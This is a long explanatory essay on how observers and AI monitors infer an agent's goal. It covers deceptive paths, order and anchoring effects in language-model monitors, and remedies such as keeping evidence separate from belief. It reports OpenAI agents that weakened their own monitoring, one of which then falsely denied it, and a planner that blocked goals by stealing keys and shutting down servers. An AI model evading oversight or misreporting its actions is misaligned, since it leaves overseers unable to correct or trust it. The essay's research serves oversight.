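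On the grid, weighting each goal's probability by the harm it would do can protect an observer from the deceptive walk to B. The observer's probability for A never exceeds 0.88 during that walk, or odds of 7.4 to 1. If reaching B would do ten times as much harm as reaching A, B has the higher expected harm at every step, so the observer guards it throughout. This helps because an agent can change how probable its goal looks more easily than how much harm the goal would do. However, the observer also guards B against innocent agents. When one walks to A through (4,2), the observer doesn't switch to A until the eighth move. The method also fails if the observer is too sure of the wrong goal. The observer who reuses old evidence reaches odds of about 22,000 to 1 on A, so B would have to be more than 22,000 times as harmful for the observer to keep guarding it.

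The same trade-off applies to the suspicious agents. If a check always prevents the harm, checking an agent with a 0.4 per cent chance of being dangerous is worthwhile when the harm is more than about 260 times the cost of the check, which may be true of an explosion but not of a stolen box.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka restrict their 2007 method to agents that do not change their behaviour because someone is watching. Their later chapter in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition* combines this method with a detector for abnormal behaviour. The method can catch an agent that takes an ordinary-looking route to a harmful goal, because the agent's expected cost can be high even if its behaviour does not seem abnormal. The detector may flag strange behaviour even when no harmful goal on the observer's list explains it.

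## Do language models revise their guess about a goal as evidence accumulates?

Companies now use language models to read records of what other AI agents have done and judge what those agents were trying to do. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran such a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which staff had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. It also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, though that comparison leaves out any cases that both the monitor and the employees missed. OpenAI has found that more capable models are better at detecting misaligned behaviour. A monitor's first guess about an agent can still be wrong, and the monitor is only useful if later actions can change that guess.

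### Four models on the standard problems

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, the source of the landmark method's accuracy figures, also tests four language models on the same problems. "Zero-shot" means the models got no worked examples or task-specific training. The prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score, and finally explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was on that list.

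The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all four domains.

| Share of actions shown | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that anyone can download, came close to the landmark method's 98.8 per cent when it saw the whole plan. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, improved more slowly. GPT-4o's final score was almost the same as its first. Qwen 3.5, a small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, often returned no answer, so its results reveal little about how it weighs evidence.

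GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o both did worse with 30 per cent of the actions than with 10 per cent, because they narrowed their lists too soon. GPT-5.4 cut its list from 4.6 goals on average to 2.0, often dropping the true goal. In one Blocks World problem it correctly narrowed the candidates to four, then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS cut its list less, from 4.9 goals to 3.5, and its accuracy held steady.

A goal's position in the list of candidates also seemed to matter. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o tended to favour the first candidate, and that all the models gave less weight to those in the middle. They didn't reorder the lists to measure the effect, so its size is unknown.

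### Was GPT-4o really unmoved?

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relied on what it already knew about the domains and failed to use the new evidence. Its accuracy suggests this, but the measure favours long lists of goals, which are more likely to include the right one. In Campus, which has only two candidate goals, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent however many of the actions it saw. When it saw a tenth of them, it named 1.9 goals on average, so it usually listed both and ruled neither out.

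Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named. A random list of any length has an expected precision of one divided by the number of candidates, or about 10 per cent for these problems. GPT-4o's precision rose from 16 per cent with a tenth of the actions to 32 per cent with all of them, as the number of goals it named fell from 4.1 to 1.8. In Campus, its precision rose from 53 to 97 per cent. GPT-4o therefore did revise its guesses as it saw more actions, but far less than it should have.

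About a quarter of the overall rise comes from a change in the mix of problems. There were 429 problems at each of the lower levels but only 163 at 100 per cent, and the easy Campus problems made up a larger share there. If the mix had stayed the same, GPT-4o's final precision would have been about 28 per cent. In Dock-Worker Robots, where full plans averaged 52 actions, GPT-4o's precision was 13 per cent when it saw the whole plan, no better than a random guess among about seven goals.

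GPT-OSS looks somewhat less impressive after the same correction. When given a tenth of the actions, it was more accurate than the landmark method, but it named almost four times as many goals and had lower precision, at 28 per cent compared with 39 per cent for the landmark method.

The models had to give scores before reasoning, which was meant to stop them from reasoning their way to an answer. This probably did not work on GPT-OSS, which can reason at length before it writes its answer. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-4o produced about 900 and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. The gap between GPT-OSS and the others may therefore reflect how much each model reasoned before answering as well as its ability at the task. Longer reasoning was not sufficient, since Qwen 3.5 used even more tokens than GPT-OSS.

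The prompt also gave no indication that some actions might be missing. If a model treats an incomplete record as complete, an agent may appear to stack a block it never picked up. GPT-OSS once responded to such a gap by giving every goal the same score, but on another problem it identified the gap and continued. Qwen 3.5 once declared the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-5.4's largest improvement, from 55.0 to 78.5 per cent, came when no actions were missing, and better instructions might have produced some of it earlier.

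OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, and nobody appears to have published results for them on this benchmark. The closest recent test used open models and a harder task. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models a person's entire plan and asked them to name all the person's goals, including some the person had never stated, without a list of candidates. Any plan makes many facts true along the way, and the model had to work out which of them the person wanted. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the model that failed in the zero-shot study, named between 72 and 88 per cent of the goal facts, depending on the domain. But even after seeing every action, it got the complete set right, with nothing extra, in only 12 to 52 per cent of problems.

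### Does it matter which evidence comes first?

The zero-shot study doesn't show whether models revise their guesses, because it sampled the observed actions at random, so a larger share didn't necessarily include later actions. No model gave an answer, saw more actions and then answered again. The study measures how well models use more evidence, which is only part of what a monitor needs while an agent is still acting.

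Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, varied the order of evidence about hypotheses in biology. They placed one persuasive experimental result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same probability wherever the result stood. Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first. Qwen3, an older open model, gave it more weight when it came first if the model answered immediately, but the effect was small. Moving the result from a later place to first would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 54 per cent. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering removed most of this effect.

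Some other models show primacy more clearly. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports it for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The effect was consistent in direction, but its size varied about fivefold between test conditions. Part of the cause may be that most of these models process text strictly from left to right, so they can use earlier items when processing later ones, but not the reverse. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes training two other kinds of model to recall lists. The one that worked from left to right showed strong primacy, and the one that could read its input in both directions did not. Recalling a list is much simpler than judging evidence, though, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 suggest that a left-to-right design doesn't make primacy inevitable in judgements.

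The order of evidence matters much more when a model has to find the evidence itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds, with questions about them and documents supporting right and wrong answers. In one condition, the model received all the relevant documents in full. In the other, it saw a page of three search results and could make only three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the results supporting the right and wrong answers, and measured how much more often the model gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows results for six of the ten models, in percentage points.

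| Model | Order effect when searching | Order effect with all evidence supplied | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Nine of the ten models showed no detectable order effect when they were given all the evidence at once. When the models searched for the evidence themselves, nine showed an order effect, and the tenth, Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. The two conditions also differed in difficulty, because a searching model sees only short extracts until it opens a document, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

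The models went wrong in different ways when the document supporting the wrong answer came first. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the document supporting the right answer, but it did so 43 per cent of the time in the 142 trials where it left that document unopened. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document supporting the right answer, but still chose the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those trials. After a wrong suggestion from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol also found contrary evidence in its searches much less often, while Opus 5 lost no accuracy.

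These questions were not about anyone's goal, but a monitor that receives a short log in full is similar to the models that received every document. A monitor that must choose which files to open in a long record is more like the models that searched, and only this kind would be at much risk of being misled by what it opens first.

### Does a model defend its own first answer?

A monitor that judges an agent repeatedly may also see its own earlier judgements. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that seeing their own earlier answer made models more confident in it and less willing to change it when they received contrary advice. This resembles Pitz's finding with coloured chips, where people favoured what they already believed as long as they could see their last answer.

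Earlier scores can have a similar effect when models grade work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models clearly shifted their scores after seeing a previous one, though the effect was weakest for code reviews. A monitor that reads another monitor's verdict before forming its own might be influenced in the same way.

Results are less consistent in studies that follow a model's beliefs from one piece of evidence to the next. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the earlier experiments with bags of chips for seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. In one task, the models saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next result after each flip. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models adjusted too little and large ones often adjusted too much, becoming nearly certain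 of heads or tails when the evidence supported only a moderate preference.

An observer can revise its guess too much or too little, and we can tell which without knowing the right answer. If an observer updates correctly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next update from its current belief. For example, someone who is 80 per cent sure of A and expects to become surer should already be surer. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to define belief entrenchment, in which a model's updates predictably favour what it already believes.

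*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to models that choose biochemical candidates and learn from the results, and rules out entrenchment. The models seemed to overwrite most of their initial belief as soon as the first data arrived. The researchers used another model to estimate these beliefs from written reasoning, so the measurements are indirect. Still, a model may easily give up an unspoken expectation when it sees data, even if it defends a visible answer against someone's advice.

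*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer to goal recognition, because the models had to infer hidden facts such as an opponent's type of strategy. It reports that their updates were roughly Bayesian in the early rounds and became less so as the interaction went on. An observer with this weakness could interpret the first few actions well and then fail to use a later one that reveals the goal.

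### Reading an agent's log

No published study appears to test directly whether a model that monitors an agent gives too much weight to the agent's first actions. In a related test, Bounite and Iklassov (2026, *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*) gave seven model judges the same evidence in a different order. Six judges changed their decision on 17 to 91 per cent of 98 proposed actions, and the seventh did so on 7 per cent. Giving too much weight to early evidence could explain these changes, but so could favouring the latest evidence or judging erratically.

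*StepShield* (2026) measures how early a detector flags an agent that has gone rogue. A model acting as judge scored 0.71 for early intervention on runs of 3 to 8 steps, but only 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. The researchers also varied how much of the earlier record the judge could read:

| Earlier steps available | Early-intervention score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Last 3 | 0.56 |
| Last 5 | 0.59 |
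| All | 0.55 |

The researchers attribute the drop at the end to irrelevant early steps diluting the signal. A primacy effect would produce the same pattern if a harmless opening made the judge too lenient. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and a difference of 0.04 is small in any case.

Current models are also limited at identifying an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them, even with help organising the record, according to *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). Some got better at finding the relevant evidence but worse at interpreting the decision.

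A proper test of primacy would be harder to design than the biology experiment because the order of an agent's actions is evidence about its goal, as when an agent on the small grid goes up before going right. Experimental results can be shuffled freely. To test primacy here, researchers would have to keep the actions and their time stamps the same and change only the order in which the monitor reads them. If the monitor then reached different conclusions about the same agent, the reading order would be the cause.

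### When a record fits two aims

A monitor may be unable to determine an agent's goal even if it weighs every action correctly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring while doing routine coding work. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story published by The Pulse of NH, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied it. OpenAI knew what the agents had done and some of their reasoning, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" for why they did it.

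Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI is considering two explanations. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. An agent that follows instructions too zealously could leave much the same record as one that is looking for an excuse. Under Bayes' rule, if the record is equally likely under both explanations, it doesn't change the odds between them. The false denial may be some evidence of evasion, but a model can also misreport its own work by mistake.

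OpenAI therefore plans to gather new evidence by running paired evaluations, restarting agents from the same point to see how else they might continue, and examining the models' internal activity. For example, a paired evaluation could use two versions of a task in which an agent that reads an instruction too broadly would remove a component. The component would be a safety monitor in one version and an unrelated tool of similar importance to the work in the other. A merely overzealous agent should remove both about equally often, while one that tends to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often.

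## What helps a monitor to revise a wrong first guess?

Paired evaluations like the ones OpenAI plans produce new evidence, but new evidence corrects a wrong guess only if the monitor gives it enough weight. If the monitor is a program, the weight it gives new evidence depends largely on what it stores.

### Keep the evidence apart from the belief

An observer can correct a wrong first guess more easily by keeping the original priors and a separate total of the evidence for each goal, and recalculating the probabilities from them each time. In the cost-based model, that total is the goal's cost difference. An observer who stores only a current belief can't tell which observations produced it, so they can easily count one twice and will find it very hard to remove one. At (7,3) on the 12-step walk to B, an observer who recalculates from the original priors gives A a probability of 0.02, while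 one who counts old moves repeatedly gives it 0.98. An observer who also keeps the observations themselves can delete a false one and recalculate.

A monitor that counts each move only once can still give extra weight to moves that agree with its current guess if β depends on that guess, as it does under the confidence rule. A designer can avoid this by setting β from how efficiently similar agents have behaved before, or by using Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, which lowers β when a path suits no goal.

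A program that follows these rules can't overweight early evidence. People and language models don't reliably follow rules, so experiments are needed to find out what helps them. Hiding people's previous answers helped in Pitz's chip experiment, and most of the language models Xiao and Yu tested showed no order effect when given all the evidence at once. A language-model monitor could therefore reread the whole log without seeing its earlier verdicts, though long logs cause other problems.

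### Leave room for a goal that is not on the list

A different fault arises when the list of candidates omits the true goal. The observer can guard against this by reserving some probability for "something else". Suppose it gets a prior of 0.05, and A and B share the remaining 0.95 equally. The observer can't calculate a cost difference for an unknown goal, so the simplest choice is to score it as if the agent had wasted no moves. With β at 1, the reserve has these effects:

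| Agent's path | P(A), no reserve | P(A), with reserve | P(something else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to (4,3) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Up to (4,5), then back to (4,3) | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Straight to the coffee bar at (0,6) | 0.9997 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The agent that turned back one step short of A wasted four moves if it wanted A and six if it wanted B. Without the reserve, the observer still concludes that the goal is A, whereas with it the observer concludes that the goal is probably not on the list. The walk to the coffee bar is perfectly efficient for A, so even with the reserve the observer can't tell that the agent is going to the coffee bar, but the reserve keeps the observer from becoming nearly certain of A.

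The result depends on how the observer scores the unknown goal. If the observer assumes two wasted moves for it instead of none, A is again the most probable goal after the agent turns back, with a probability of 0.52. A designer would have to choose this number and the prior from records of how often earlier agents had unlisted goals and how those agents behaved.

### Choose where to look

When observations fit every goal equally well, an observer needs new evidence rather than better calculations. In active goal recognition, the observer chooses where to look, or acts in some other way, to distinguish between the possible goals. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of a terrorist trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police can block only one route, but they have a drone. Every route to the airport passes the library, and no efficient route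 to either station does. A sighting at the library would therefore point to the airport, but one in the city centre wouldn't help the police because all the routes begin there.

Shvo and McIlraith automated this choice with landmarks. Their program looks for a landmark shared by as few candidate goals as possible, plans how to check it, and passes the result to an ordinary recogniser. They compared this with passive observation on 15 problems in each of seven domains. With active observation, the share of observations still to come when the recogniser settled on the right goal was higher in every domain, by between 5.5 and 21.8 percentage points. In a domain where agents collect keys to cross a grid, 10 per cent of the wrong goals remained after a fifth of the observations, compared with 80 per cent for the passive observer.

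These gains don't count the time the observer needs to plan and carry out a check, as if the drone arrived at once. The agents also always followed optimal plans, whereas a terrorist who took a detour past the library on the way to the station could lead the program to eliminate the true goal. To be able to revise a wrong guess, an observer should make a goal less probable rather than eliminate it.

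An active observer can also interfere with the agent unintentionally. Shvo and McIlraith normally barred actions that could affect the agent's plans. When they allowed such actions, the planner ruled out goals by making them impossible where it could. Its options included changing locks, stealing keys and shutting down servers.

### Learn from an empty view

Sometimes the most useful observation is that the agent did not appear where it was expected. Suppose the observer sees the agent at (4,3) and gives goal A a probability of 0.88. An efficient agent heading for A must step next onto (4,4), where there is a camera, but the camera doesn't detect it. If one A-bound agent in ten would go another way or pass the camera undetected, and no B-bound agent would go there at all, the odds on A fall from 7.4 to 0.74, and its probability drops to 0.42. But if an A-bound agent would know about the camera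 and always walk round it, the odds stay at 7.4 because the empty view is no evidence against A.

Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, built an observer that uses this kind of evidence at every step. It keeps a probability j for each combination of the agent's position s and goal g, and updates it by

jₜ(s, g) ∝ P(oₜ | s, uₜ) × Σ P(s | s′, g) × jₜ₋₁(s′, g),

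where the sum runs over the agent's possible previous positions s′, uₜ is the observer's own position and direction, and oₜ is what it sees. The sum predicts where an agent with each goal would be by now. The first factor then compares that prediction with the view. If the view is empty, every combination that would have put the agent in sight loses probability. Adding up j over all positions gives the probability of each goal.

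The researchers tested this on simulated grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see up to five cells ahead. The agents followed private cost maps, so their paths could look wasteful. Each row of the table shows the percentage of 50 problems in which the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end.

| Grid and starting distance | Random movement | Search and follow | Greedy search | Planned search |
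|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, 3 cells | 24 | 66 | 82 | 82 |
| 10 × 10, 5 cells | 12 | 46 | 76 | 70 |
| 10 × 10, 7 cells | 18 | 34 | 68 | 66 |
| 20 × 20, 3 cells | 28 | 54 | 80 | 86 |
| 20 × 20, 5 cells | 16 | 24 | 70 | 60 |
| 20 × 20, 10 cells | 12 | 16 | 60 | 30 |

The random and search-and-follow observers used a passive recogniser that ignored empty views, while the greedy and planned searches used the joint probabilities. The greedy observer headed for the agent's most probable position. The planned search tried to find the most informative moves, but on the large grids it looked only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few to find the agent.

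These observers differed in how they moved as well as in how they reasoned, so Zhang and colleagues also ran both kinds of inference on identical sequences of observations. The joint probabilities did better in every setting. This is good evidence that empty views help, at least when agents ignore the observer, as these agents did.

### Heuer's claim and his remedy

Human analysts can't simply be given a new formula to correct a wrong first guess. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) argued that a deceiver should reinforce what the target already believes, because this is far easier than changing the target's mind. In one of his examples from the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it controlled, hoping to make its other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans kept believing in the agent's loyalty, however blatantly the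 agent behaved.

Heuer thought that analysts hold on to wrong judgements partly because information arrives one report at a time. A single report is rarely strong enough to overturn their view, and they seldom review all the reports together. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, by their own accounts, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's. Once analysts have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation also have an interest in defending it. Heuer drew mainly on laboratory experiments, and acknowledged that it is hard to show that a particular historical mistake had these causes.

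Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, popularised by his CIA-published book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Taking one piece of evidence at a time, the analyst marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, and later removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future events that would count for or against it.

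The table should stop an analyst from considering only the favourite hypothesis, or from counting evidence that fits every hypothesis as support for the favourite. It keeps the evidence separate from the belief, as separate totals do in a program. But it leaves out prior probabilities, and counting the evidence against a hypothesis is a crude substitute for using likelihoods. The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "proven process", but controlled tests have not supported that claim.

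### Does the table work?

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether the method helps people recover from a misleading start. Twenty-four people, half with experience as intelligence analysts, judged three explanations for an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured two explanations, a mistake in loading the gun and sabotage by a crew member. The researchers judged that, by the end, the evidence favoured the third, a spark caused by friction.

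After the last round, both groups still had the most confidence in the loading mistake. On average, people who used the table gave the loading mistake 36 points out of 100 and friction 32. People who did not use it gave the loading mistake 43 and friction 29, but the difference in how far the groups moved towards friction was not statistically significant. Cheikes and colleagues call their evidence of anchoring weak, partly because participants did not always agree with the researchers' ratings of the evidence.

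The method had a clearer effect on how inexperienced people weighed new evidence. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought later evidence supported it was 0.77 without the table and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.30, and the difference was not significant. Each group had only five or seven people, and those without the table rated the evidence only at the end, unlike those with it.

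*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received training in the method. All the analysts then judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

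| Measure | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

Training made analysts more attentive to which facts were informative, but no more accurate. It also seems to have distracted them from the priors. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. The figure for matching conclusions among untrained analysts covers the 16 whose working the researchers could check. Because the analysts received all the facts at once, the experiment measures accuracy but provides little evidence about how people correct a first guess.

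The version of the method that the Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts also did not significantly reduce the proportion of people who showed order effects or confirmation bias in an exercise adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The groups were small, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

These findings are relevant to intelligence work too. The meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in that field. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, notes that most reasoning errors occur in experts as well as novices and are hard to remove.

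Simpler exercises may help more. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which people were less inclined to discount contrary evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had supported the opposite conclusion. They also cite a training game, tested by Morewedge and colleagues in 2015, that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

### Bring in someone who missed the beginning

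Heuer thought that people who come to a problem late, when the information is better, have an advantage over analysts who have followed it from the start. An organisation could use this by giving the later evidence to a second observer. Suppose a newcomer starts watching the 12-step walk to B when the agent is at (4,3). One step later, at (5,3), the newcomer gives B a probability of 0.88, while an observer who has counted every move once still gives it 0.50.

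The newcomer is right here only because the early moves were misleading. If the agent had been heading for A and had made a small detour to the right, ignoring the early moves would have been a mistake. Both observers' verdicts also use the latest move, so multiplying their odds would count it twice. Their disagreement is more useful as a reason to recheck the whole record.

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a critic who hasn't seen the early evidence helps a monitor revise a wrong first guess. The nearest evidence supports having a critic. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, people tried to discover hidden rules by playing cards, and a partner who challenged them more than doubled their success. In one of the experiments, telling people to look for evidence against their own idea worked about as well.

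### Act now or wait?

A monitor that is slow to commit may correct its guess too late. Suppose guards act only when the probability of B reaches 0.9. With β at 1, an observer who counts each move once assigns B that probability at (7,3), two moves before the agent arrives. With β at 0.1, the probability is still only 0.69 when the agent reaches B.

How much certainty to demand depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an agent is dangerous, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of stopping a harmless agent. Assume that stopping a dangerous agent always prevents the harm. The expected cost of intervening now is

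(1 − p) × C.

Suppose the monitor instead waits for one more observation and intervenes only if it looks bad. Let w be the chance that a dangerous agent finishes first, m the chance that the observation misses a dangerous agent, and f the chance that it wrongly implicates a harmless one. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × H × [w + (1 − w) × m] + (1 − p) × f × C,

plus whatever the observation itself costs.

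If p is 0.3, H is 100 and C is 20, intervening now has an expected loss of 14. If m and f are both 0.1, waiting has an expected loss of 4.4 when there is no risk that the agent finishes first, and 17.9 when that risk is 50 per cent. Waiting is better if the risk is below about 36 per cent. A milder intervention can make it better to act at once. If a pause would prevent the harm and the loss to a harmless agent were only 2, pausing now would have an expected loss of 1.4, which is lower than that of waiting even when there is no risk that the agent finishes first.

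Amato and Baisero (2019), also in a paper called *Active Goal Recognition*, studied when an observer with other work to do should look. In one simulation, an agent walked along a corridor to one of 21 doors, which the observer had to open. Opening the right door when the agent was there earned 100 points, and a mistake lost 100. Each step of other work earned 10 points, and each look lost 2. The best strategy was to work for the first few steps, when a look would reveal little about the agent's door, and then look every few steps. It earned 205 points on average, compared with 157 for an observer who only worked and 223 for one who could always see the agent without losing points.

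These calculations use the observer's own probabilities, so a wrong first guess can make checking it seem pointless. With H at 100 and C at 20, intervening is worthwhile only when p is above one sixth. Suppose p should be 0.3, but the monitor is so sure of a harmless explanation that it puts p at 0.001. A bad-looking observation of the kind described above would raise this only to 0.009, so the monitor would conclude that no such observation could change its decision and that making one would be a waste. Some checks should therefore follow a fixed schedule, however confident the monitor is.
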